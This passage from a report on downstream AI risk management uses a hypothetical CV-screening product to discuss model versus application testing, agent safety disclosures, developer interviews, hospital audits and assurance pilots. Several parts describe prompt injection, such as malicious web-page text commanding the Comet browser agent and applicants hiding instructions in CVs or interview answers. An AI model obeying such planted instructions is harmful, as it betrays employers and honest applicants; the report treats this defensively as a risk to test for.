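They extend the argument to disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for someone who then adds misleading context. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones.

Parts of this argument are out of date. In early 2024, people typically asked a chatbot for text and did the rest by hand. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page behind the link and collects the passwords can see the whole scheme, so it has much better grounds for refusing. A careful criminal could still divide the work between several accounts so that no session looks suspicious, but that takes effort, and the developer might notice a pattern across the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think misuse is easier to identify afterwards, from hundreds of requests, than by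 judging one request at a time.

The paper also argued that models add little to what would-be bioterrorists can find on the internet, and that the hard part is the laboratory work. That claim was about what models could do in 2024, and it needs retesting with each new generation. The phishing argument does not depend on capability in the same way, because a better model still cannot see an attachment that nobody shows it.

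Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) accepts many of the essay's points but rejects its title. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training models for safety is not useless. They also accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such images are harmful in any context.

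Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias. The CV-screening product shows why it still applies to some extent. Suppose tests establish that the model scores applicants with career gaps three points too low. One employer interviews everyone above a fixed score, and ten qualified applicants with career gaps miss out on interviews because those three points put them just below it. Another employer reads every CV and uses the scores only to decide which to read first, so nobody loses an interview because of the bias. Anyone with access to the model can measure the bias, but its effect on applicants depends on how the employer uses the scores.

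The same output can also help one person and harm another. A sentence pointing out a 14-month gap in a CV is useful advice to an applicant who has asked for help with a job application. If the same sentence appears next to a low score on a recruiter's screen, and the applicant spent those months having cancer treatment, it could be evidence of unlawful discrimination.

### The developer's own chatbot and its API

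Developers add some safeguards to their own products and not to the model, so a company that uses the same model through an API may not get them. For example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* recounts that in early 2024 Anthropic announced a trial in which questions about voting would trigger a pop-up in its Claude chatbot. The pop-up sent users to TurboVote, a website run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic explained that it did not train its model often enough to provide current information about specific elections. Because the pop-up was part of the chatbot's interface, another company's voter guide built on the same model would have had the same outdated knowledge but no pop-up.

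Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 closely contested races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

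Gardner does not say whether the researchers used Claude through Anthropic's chatbot or its API. The choice could affect the error rates, because an API test might leave out safeguards that the chatbot has.

Anthropic's own evidence that the safeguards worked came from a test earlier in the year, in which it put more than 600 questions about the midterms to two models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. They searched the web in 92% and 95% of cases, respectively. The test did not establish whether the answers were right, and a model can search, find an old page and repeat last year's deadline. In mid-October the company also announced that Claude would draw on official voting data from Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

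Without separate error rates for the chatbot and the API, an outsider cannot tell how much the chatbot's safeguards help. Either result would be a problem for a company that builds on the API. If Claude makes far fewer errors in the chatbot, the company has to supply the missing safeguards itself. If the error rates are similar, copying the chatbot's safeguards would not help much.

Developers also know less about how people use other companies' products than about how they use the developers' own. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, were about elections or voting, based on an analysis of 250,000 conversations. That figure does not cover a voter guide that uses Claude through the API, where nearly every question would be about voting.

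The gap between product and API has come up before, and at more than one company. Fortune (2024) reported that when an earlier test found chatbots giving bad election information, Meta's spokesman dismissed it as "meaningless" because it did not reproduce what people see in a chatbot. He said Meta had a guide for companies using its models through an API, but he was not sure whether the guide mentioned elections. His objection is fair for Meta's own chatbot, but the test may have been closer to what the customers of a company using the API would get.

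The software company in the example therefore has to test its product through the same API, with the same settings, that employers will use. If one of its programmers pastes ten CVs into the developer's chatbot and likes the answers, the company learns little about the product.

### When the model changes

All of these comparisons depend on the model staying the same. Developers regularly replace their models, so an application that passed its tests in March may behave differently in June even if the software company has not changed it.

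The midterms test found one such change. Over the whole study, 6% of the sources that the AI products cited were social media and 4.6% were candidates' campaign websites. In October, the products cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social media combined. Citations of Instagram fell most sharply. The companies may have released new models, altered their search tools or changed their rules on sources. A user of these products could not have told which, and would probably not have noticed the change. It may have been an improvement, but a newsroom that had checked the products' sources in the summer would still have had to check them again.

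A newer model can also be better at most tasks and no safer in a particular application. Zou and colleagues compared models from the same developer. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not proportionally harder to attack. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. The same attacks also tended to work on related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So if the software company moves to its developer's next model, it cannot assume that the old weaknesses are gone or that its old guardrails cover the new model's weaknesses.

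Chance variation makes such changes harder to detect. When Fraser and colleagues put the same unsafe requests to the same model five times, the results differed, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning. Suppose the software company runs its test CVs five times on the old model and finds that applicants with career gaps score between 2.0 and 3.1 points lower than similar applicants without them. A difference of 2.9 points on the new model would be within that range, but 5.6 would be a reason for concern. The company could recognise this only if it had measured the old model more than once.

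When a developer updates a base model that a company has fine-tuned, the company has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. This produces a new model with its own random seed and refusal rate. Neither the developer's tests of the new base model nor the company's tests of its old fine-tuned model cover it.

### What the developer's tests do establish

Evidence that a model can do something carries over to applications better than evidence that it cannot. If a developer shows that its model can find flaws in software, an application that uses the model can probably do so too, unless something blocks it. But a better scaffold may bring out an ability that the developer's tests did not find. A negative result is still quite informative for an ordinary integrator, because the base model limits what scaffolding can achieve, and the people building the CV-screening product are not trying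 to reach that limit.

Model-level results also help in choosing between models. In the 2025 contest, Claude models resisted attacks best, and the differences between developers were large. The software company could use such results to shortlist models, then attack its own product running on each one. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that succeed against more robust models tend to work on weaker ones too, so the company could sensibly start with the attacks that beat the most robust model.

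Some safeguards belong in the model because every application needs them. No employer, recruiter or applicant has a legitimate use for sexual images of children, and training the model to refuse such requests protects every application whose builder leaves the model unaltered. Having thousands of integrators each build that protection would be wasteful and much less reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that someone can always misuse a model, and that testers who try to provoke a model into harm should look for early signs of what attackers will soon be able to do instead of asking whether misuse is possible. If testers reported that new models had become much better at writing convincing false work histories, the software company would have reason to check references more carefully, whichever model it uses itself.

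The developer's tests therefore save the software company a lot of work. The company lacks the specialists and secure facilities to find out whether a model could help make a nerve agent, and it does not need them. It can spend its testing time on how its application handles career gaps, foreign degrees and white text on a white page.

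## How far does downstream risk management lag behind, and why?

It is hard to find out how many companies test their own applications, because few publish the results. The evidence comes from public documents, interviews with application developers, and surveys of organisations that use the applications.

### What the makers of 30 agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count of public documents, covering 30 AI agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers selected them from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be general-purpose and able to plan a task, choose its own tools and change things in the outside world with little supervision. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a prominent or billion-dollar company. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT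 Agent. Five work mainly through a web browser or directly on the user's device, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own work. The index excludes agents built for a single field, so the CV-screening product would not have qualified.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price, underlying model, emergency stop and outside testing. They relied on public information and did not test the agents' behaviour. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

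Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries (about 8%) in the other 37 fields. The companies are therefore fairly open about what their products do but much less open about how safe those products are.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information | Share |
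|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms (13) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications (12) | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All 30 agents | 135 of 240 | 56% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the company disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had their own system card, a report on how a company tested a product and what risks it found. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying models, and the three agents with documented third-party testing come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Almost every agent in the Index runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, but companies that build on another company's model rarely publish tests of what they add.

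How much safety information a company reports may depend as much on its size and resources as on whether it trained the model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, which trains its own models in China, tied with Manus for last, with information in one field. Microsoft, whose platform lets customers build agents, was among the companies that reported most consistently.

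According to the Index, consumer products also more often come with built-in limits on what the agent can do or defences against prompt injection. Platforms for building agents, such as those of Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but don't mention a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting other systems. An employer that built a recruiting agent on one of these platforms would have to know which guardrails it needed and switch them on.

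### Comet and HubSpot

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that can carry out tasks on web pages. Once given a task, the agent works without stopping for approval, and the user cannot easily intervene before it finishes. Security researchers found several weaknesses in 2025. Text on a malicious web page could act as a command, and a specially written link could extract data from services connected to the browser.

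Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's browser, Comet, as an agent, no third-party testing and no benchmark results, although it was among the most autonomous products in the Index. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection. But a recruiter who used such a browser to look through applicants' online portfolios would have very little published evidence on whether an instruction hidden in a portfolio could make the browser access the employer's email.

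HubSpot's Breeze Agents let businesses automate work without programming. A customer fills in a template, and the agent can then start by itself when, for example, a database record changes. Actions require a person's approval by default, but the customer can set up background agents that run without it. The agents work mainly with the company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

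HubSpot documents its compliance with several security and privacy standards. It also reports that an outside company, PacketLabs, tried to break into the product, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe this kind of agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, and neither company can see all of it. A safety field may therefore be empty because neither company could have completed the test alone.

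### What happens inside companies that build applications

Staufer and colleagues note that their method may miss internal tests. A company may test its agent thoroughly and not publish the results, so an empty field does not prove that it did no testing. Interviews give some idea of what companies do internally.

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for about an hour each. The developers' agents worked in areas such as customer support, IT and corporate services. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the order. Each then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes and consequences and the controls against both.

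The interviews revealed many safeguards that a product page might not mention. Fourteen developers had added checks on whether the agent completed its task correctly, some using a second model as the checker. Eleven filtered the agent's inputs and outputs, nine restricted the data and tools it could access, and seven had people approve or revise its actions.

The developers mostly put risks to the product first. Fourteen considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, and 11 what would happen if it broke a regulation. They gave less attention to more distant harms such as job losses. If a team with the same priorities built a CV-screening product, it would probably fix scores that changed from day to day for the same CV before it checked whether the product penalised career gaps. An employer would soon complain about unstable scores, but a rejected applicant would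 have no way of knowing that a career gap had lowered their score.

Even developers who wanted to reduce a risk often did not know how. One developer called the team's own safeguard, a disclaimer, "just giving up". Ten had trouble assessing risks, including one whose client could not supply enough realistic examples to test on. Thirteen found that mature controls did not yet exist. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, because many of the controls also relied on language models and could fail in similar ways.

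These developers are probably better equipped than most to manage risk. IBM has an AI ethics board and internal governance software, and the researchers recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied a broader group in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models, most of whom they found through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. The study covers pre-trained models in general, including image-recognition models, and mostly concerns ordinary software rather than safety-critical systems.

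Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested for failures, some by combining automatic measures with human review and others by trying a few random questions. Before choosing a model, only five reviewed information about its robustness or ethical problems, and only three considered who would use the software and what would be sensitive for those people. Eight relied to some extent on their suppliers to have prevented failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models and "don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

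The survey found that developers pay least attention to what happens after release. About 13% never collected feedback from users about AI failures, and collecting it had the lowest average score of any practice surveyed. Developers also rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important of eight concerns, although 81% still called it very or extremely important. Such use played a part in 31% of the incidents in the database, including one in which an HR system dismissed employees without any human check. Press coverage influences which incidents reach such a database, so the 31% is not an estimate of how often such use contributes to harm. But it does suggest that developers who test only the model's answers will miss many of the ways people are harmed.

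### What hospitals test

The best figures on deployers come from US hospitals. They cover predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, but not generative AI such as chatbots. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, cites a study of 2,425 hospitals that used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. Well-resourced health systems did more of this than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

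Monitoring after introduction is also incomplete. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored their tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not continuously check for changes in performance.

Such percentages depend on how a survey defines evaluation. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as testing for accuracy or bias only if it tested most or all of its predictive AI. If the study of 2,425 hospitals used a similar definition, some of the 56% counted as not assessing bias may have assessed it for one or two tools.

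Local tests matter because a model can perform much worse on a hospital's own patients than its supplier reports. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of medical records software. Outside researchers measured how well the model ranked patients who developed sepsis above those who did not. It scored 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had advertised far better performance.

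Hospitals can test such tools more easily than employers can, because they usually find out what happened to their patients, while employers usually don't find out what happened to the applicants they rejected. The hospital figures do not cover how many employers test CV-screening products, but it would be surprising if small employers did better than hospitals.

### Good reasons for doing less

Some of the difference between model developers and everyone else is reasonable. A company may have good reasons to keep its test results private, for instance because they would show attackers which prompts get past its guardrails. It could still share them with a customer under a confidentiality agreement, and that exchange would not appear in the public record.

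Security certificates are common too. Only five of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented compliance standard, and 18 had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws. SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two of the standards the researchers looked for, cover how an organisation protects data and systems. Such a certificate is useful to an employer because CVs contain a lot of personal information, but it doesn't show that the software company ranks CVs fairly.

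Some industries also had risk rules long before they had language models. Ziosi and colleagues point to ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices. US bank supervisors published guidance in 2011 on testing and controlling the models that banks use. One of the IBM developers, whose agent answers questions about credit cards, said mistakes were not tolerable in the product because regulations were at stake. The lag is probably smaller in such industries, although the hospital figures show that regulation does not guarantee local testing.

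Fixing a fault once in the model can also take less work than fixing it many times downstream. Suppose 2,000 companies build on a model that readily follows instructions hidden in documents. If each spends 50 hours on a workaround, they spend 100,000 hours in total. The developer might reduce the problem for all of them with 5,000 hours of extra training and testing. Established safety standards also favour this approach, ranking inherently safe design above added guards, and guards above instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

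The same argument applies to evaluation. Staufer and colleagues suggest that relying on a few models could simplify it, because testers can concentrate on those models.

But the developer cannot manage every downstream risk. Williams and colleagues think upstream developers are unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to adapt their models to many different uses. A developer can make its model less likely to follow hidden instructions in CVs, but it cannot decide which foreign qualifications an employer should accept for an accounting job. Somebody downstream therefore has to test how the product treats those qualifications.

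Downstream organisations lag behind model developers, who are themselves still learning to manage risk and set a low standard in some respects. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management. Few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Other studies found that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

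### Standards written for another kind of product

Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for AI risk management, including ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mainly address narrow AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as detecting tumours in scans. Its maker can describe the intended use, choose suitable data and test the result, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every use.

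This explains less about applications than about models. The CV-screening product has one purpose, known users and an identifiable group of people it can harm, and much of a standard for narrow AI would therefore suit it well. The difficulty comes from the general-purpose model inside it. Newer guidance, such as the voluntary profile by Barrett and colleagues, covers products built on such models.

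Deciding what a risk assessment should cover is a more serious problem. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation determine its role in relation to the AI system, which is difficult when one company has several roles. Ziosi and colleagues found little practical guidance for products built from several suppliers' parts.

The software company could reasonably draw its boundary in several places, from around only its own code and system prompt to around a wider system that also includes the model, the cloud platform's filters, the program that extracts text from CVs and the database of foreign qualifications. If it draws the boundary narrowly, it may overlook a mistake that arises when the text extractor scrambles a two-column CV and the model then reads two jobs as one. A wider boundary would include that mistake, but the company would have to assess parts that other companies can change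 without asking.

One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that goes into a product. Ziosi and colleagues mention such proposals, but there is still no standard way to list components. For the CV-screening product, a useful list would give the model's version and each component's supplier. If a component then changed, the company would at least know which tests to repeat. It would still have to agree with its suppliers on who repairs a fault that appears only when two components work together.

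The IBM interviews show how hard this can be even within one company. Fifteen of the 35 developers had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team did not prioritize, so the developer's own team had to find a workaround. The software company could face the same problem with a supplier that has thousands of customers and little reason to put its request first.

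### Safety criteria and attention aimed at a few developers

According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. The frameworks mainly address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company adds safeguards or restricts access.

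Ziosi and colleagues explain that these thresholds use capability as a substitute for risk. The UK nuclear industry, by contrast, states its criteria in terms of harm. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A capability threshold gives no such probability and often leaves out the setting in which people use the model. It also suits poorly those harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

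A company that applied this approach to a CV-screening product could conclude that it needed no safeguards, because reading a CV is an ordinary ability that would not trigger any of these thresholds. Limits on wrongful rejections and on the gap between groups would be far more useful, and the company could set them without a new theory of frontier AI.

The focus on a few developers is partly justified. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause a very large number of deaths, and only a few companies train the most capable models. Governments can inspect 12 companies more easily than many thousands. New frameworks from the EU, China and the G7 also emphasise model evaluations, transparency and incident reporting for general-purpose AI.

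But this attention leaves less for the stage when people use a product. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks give less systematic attention to how a model is deployed, what it can access and how it connects to other software. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents that cover only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. For example, an employer might see a 200-page report on the model behind its CV-screening product and assume that someone had tested the screening itself.

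### Thousands of companies, many of them small

Model developers are few and mostly rich. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations in many countries, and Williams and colleagues expect their number to grow. Some employ specialists in safety and law, while others are teams of two programmers with an API account.

In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 74% of respondents agreed that a lack of money and time made it hard to deal with AI failures, and 83% agreed that a lack of staff did. Respondents also had difficulty with gaps in testing methods and benchmarks (85%) and with unclear policies (79%), such as a rule that bans "untrusted" software libraries without defining "untrusted". Most respondents had only a few years of experience with deep learning, so some of their difficulties may reflect inexperience.

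Practices also differ with the size of the company. Company policy requires one interviewee, at a large company, to encrypt datasets before transferring them. Another, in a small team, relies on a verbal agreement to protect data.

Many testing costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a proper test for bias against career gaps costs the software company €40,000. If it has 500 customers, that is €80 each, which it can easily add to the price. If it has five, that is €8,000 each, and it may lose them to a competitor that skipped the test. The higher cost per customer gives small companies a reason to share test materials, but applicants need the same protection whatever the company's size.

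More money would not remove every obstacle to managing risk downstream. At IBM, a very large company, 22 of the 35 developers mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, ten described competition with other business priorities, and nine were short of time. Twelve said that safeguards could make the agent less useful, for example by limiting the tools it could use or the data it could read. The benefits of preventing harm are hard to show in a project plan, and much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. How much a company invests in prevention depends partly on who pays for the harm afterwards.

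Poor information from upstream raises these costs further. *RiskRAG* (2025), a study of how developers report risks, looked at about 450,000 model cards (documents that describe a model and how to use it) on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only about 64,000 had a section on risks, and only 2,672 of those sections, or about 4%, were unique. These figures should not be applied to frontier models such as GPT or Claude, which are far more prominent than most models on Hugging Face and whose developers publish much longer reports. They do help explain why respondents to Gao's survey rated poor documentation as one of their two biggest challenges, alongside a shortage of staff.

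### Problems without a solution and work left undone

It would be unfair to blame a small integrator for failing to solve problems that specialists have not solved. Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems into three types: those on which experts disagree, those that arise because frontier AI fits badly into established risk management, and those that persist because organisations do not use accepted practices well. They treat the difficulty of defining a modular product's boundary as a case of poor fit. They say experts disagree about the reliability of many safeguards because few have a long record of use.

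The uneven quality of documentation and the neglect of deployment settings look like failures of implementation, because developers know how to write down a model's limitations and testers know that tools and settings affect behaviour. The developers of the nine agents in the Index with published capability benchmarks had the staff to run tests and were willing to publish the results, but many of these agents had no published safety evaluation. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles and only selected evidence.

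Some downstream omissions are also hard to excuse. Reading what the developer has published about a model takes an afternoon, yet only five of Gao's 16 interviewees described doing so to look for risks. Listing the people a product could harm takes even less time, and it might have led the company behind the CV-screening product to include applicants with career gaps when testing an early version. A shortage of engineers doesn't explain why a company would fail to ask its users what had gone wrong.

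Unclear responsibility is harder to judge. One IBM developer said that he could work only on making the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, and that regulatory questions were not really his concern. That is sensible if a legal team handles those questions. But nine of the 35 developers described a lack of established practices, expertise or clear responsibility for agents, and in such a company nobody may be responsible for regulatory questions, even though naming someone requires no new method or mature standard.

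Similarly, at least 17% of the hospitals in the study of 2,425 evaluated accuracy locally without assessing bias. These hospitals had already compared predictions with patient outcomes. Many could have checked for bias with little extra work by using the same records to repeat the comparison separately for men and women, or for older and younger patients. Some hospitals may not record the characteristics they need, and a small rural hospital may have too few patients in some groups for a reliable result.

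## How can an integrator or deployer assess and reduce the risk of its own application?

The company behind the CV-screening product has to create the right answers for its tests, whereas a hospital usually learns what happened to its patients. The company can collect a few thousand CVs, have recruiters judge them without seeing the product's scores, and look for qualified people the product ranked too low. Recruiters make mistakes, so two of them should judge each CV separately and a third should settle any disagreement.

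### The use, its limits and the people it affects

Before testing, the software company should add limits to its description of the product's purpose. It might restrict the product to CVs in English and rule out some uses, such as selecting staff for redundancy. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. The company's list should include a recruiter rejecting everyone who scores below 60 points without opening their CVs, even though the recruiter may just be busy. The company can discourage this by leaving out a button that rejects applicants in bulk.

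The next step is to list what could go wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes tests of 17 applications, found that testers did this in two ways. Some took a long published list of AI risks and rated each one for the application. Others first asked what mattered most to the company and to the people affected, which was often faster but sometimes meant the company had to justify its choices later. For the CV-screening product, it makes sense to start with the applicants and then use a published list to catch omissions. For example, the UK government's guidance *Responsible AI in Recruitment* mentions digital exclusion and discriminatory job advertising as well as bias. Tests of the scoring would miss people who never saw the advertisement, because they were never scored.

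The table gives part of such a list. The limits in the last column are assumptions for the example.

| What could go wrong | Whom it harms | Test before release | Assumed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for a qualified person | The applicant | Score CVs that recruiters have already judged | 2.5% of qualified applicants, after human review |
| Lower scores for career gaps | People who were ill, disabled or caring for someone | Compare error rates between groups | 2 percentage points |
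| Scrambled text from a two-column CV | Applicants with unusual layouts | Compare the extracted text with the original | 1 CV in 200 |
| Hidden instruction that raises a score | Honest applicants further down the list | Let testers attack the whole product repeatedly | No known attack still works at release |
| Explanation that mentions an illness | The applicant | Run CVs that contain health details | No case in the test set |

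### From 100 wrongful rejections to 40 or 70

Suppose the product handles 10,000 applications a month across all its customers, and 2,000 of them come from qualified people. It wrongly rejects 5% of those, or 100 people. Recruiters then review the rejections. If they restore 60% of the 100, 40 people, or 2% of qualified applicants, still lose their chance of an interview, which is within the 2.5% limit. If they tend to defer to the score and restore only 30%, 70 people, or 3.5%, lose that chance, which exceeds the limit. All these figures are assumptions, but they show how much the residual risk of the same software depends on the reviewers.

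The company could also work backwards from the limit. If reviewers restore only 30%, the company would have to cut the product's own errors from 100 a month to about 71. It can compare the cost of a better product with the cost of better review only if it has measured both.

Reviewing rejected applications takes a lot of time. If the product rejects 7,500 of the 10,000 applications and a recruiter needs two minutes for each CV, reading all the rejected ones takes 250 hours a month. Employers might instead read only the 1,500 rejected CVs with the highest scores, which takes 50 hours. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrongly rejected people are in that group. The recruiters would have to recognise three quarters of them to restore 60. Nobody reviews the other 20, whose scores are too low, perhaps because the text extractor scrambled their CVs. However careful the recruiters are, at least 20 people will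 remain wrongly rejected unless the company fixes the extractor or somebody checks a sample of the lowest-scoring CVs.

### What the published guidance adds

A company doing this work for the first time can draw on several guides. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) extends the US standards agency's general framework for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, is for organisations that build or buy AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research priorities of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and part of it covers assessing whole systems.

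| Guidance | What it adds | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 12 risks, including those from other suppliers' components, and over 200 suggested actions | Which actions its product needs and how much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A repeatable process that an auditor can certify, including an assessment of effects on people | How accurate and fair the product must be |
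| IMDA's framework for agents | Factors for rating an agent's risk, limits on its access, checks on human review | Which actions fall into which level of risk |
| Singapore Consensus | What an evaluation report should record, and attention to the organisation around the system | Nearly all the practical steps, since it is a research agenda |

None of them would give the software company its 2.5% limit, understandably, because an error rate that is tolerable for a shortlist would be far too high for a drug dose. As a result, two companies could both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while one wrongly rejects five times as many people as the other. An employer should ask for the limit and the test results as well as the certificate. Guidance written for model developers specifies even less. Barrett and colleagues, whose profile includes actions from NIST's, warn that it does not cover everything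 an application in a particular industry may need.

In the Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann recommend that evaluation reports record the system's version, its environment, the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the test to real harm. If the software company did this, it could tell next year which results still applied after it had changed the model, the prompt and the text extractor. They also describe audits of how an organisation responds to human error, insider threats or a failed component, which they note are still uncommon.

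### Seventeen applications and sixteen testing firms

Singapore has produced much of the public evidence on how companies test whole applications. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The pilot required an outside firm to test the application as well as the model. In 12 of the 17 applications, people reviewed the output as part of the normal workflow.

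Accuracy was a priority for 15 applications, and avoiding unfair bias was a priority for five. Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content, because a benchmark cannot contain the answers to questions about one company's internal documents. Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most testers ran a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

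Changi General Hospital's application reads medical reports, summarises them and recommends when a patient should return. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final recommendation with a doctor's. It then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model extracted with the correct facts, and the other ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree in ordinary software. With all three results, the hospital can see whether a mistake came from reading the report or from applying the guideline. The software company could similarly check the dates its product extracts from a CV and recalculate the years of experience with a few lines of code.

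For 13 or 14 of the applications, testers used a language model to judge the output, usually with people checking some of its judgments. This makes sense for checking the accuracy of thousands of written explanations, but it is unnecessary for identifying wrongful rejections, because the company can compare the product's decisions directly with the recruiters'.

The pilot is good evidence of what testing involves, but not of how often the applications failed, because the organisers did not ask to see the test results. The participants had agreed to let an outsider examine their products, so they were probably more careful than most.

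### Three tests of hiring products

One participant, the Taiwanese company Mind Interview, sells a tool that scores candidates' answers to three interview questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races who gave identical answers, then compared their scores. Fairly AI also checked whether the questions or the explanations touched on age, and whether good answers scored above average and bad ones below.

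Fairly AI left security out of the test because employers use the scoring tool internally. This looks like a mistake, because the answers come from candidates, who can include instructions to the model in them, just as an applicant can hide instructions in a CV.

Fairly AI's limit for bias was also lenient. It used the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose the CV-screening product wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants without a career gap and 8% of those with one. The selection rates are 96% and 92%, so the second is about 96% of the first and the product passes easily, although qualified applicants with career gaps are twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. In Fairly AI's test, the candidates' answers were identical, so a consistent difference between groups could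 come only from the tool, and there is little reason to tolerate a gap of 20%.

A later project is much closer to the example. *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* (2026) covers a product from impress.ai, a recruitment software company. The product scores CVs against job descriptions, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other models through Amazon's Bedrock platform. It also interviews candidates by chat, with no person involved. The testing firm, Asenion (formerly Fairly AI), took CVs for its bias audit from a library of 50,000 invented ones, then built a second set that matched the proportions of Singapore's population. Large samples of every group make a bias easier to find, and a sample that matches the population helps to estimate how many people the bias would affect.

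The work took about 100 hours at impress.ai and 120 at Asenion over four months. At an assumed €100 an hour, that is €22,000. Part of the cost was avoidable, because testers could reach the main feature only by logging in as a user and the two companies had to write special code to run tests in bulk. The case study omits the results of the bias audit, so an employer considering the product would have to ask for them.

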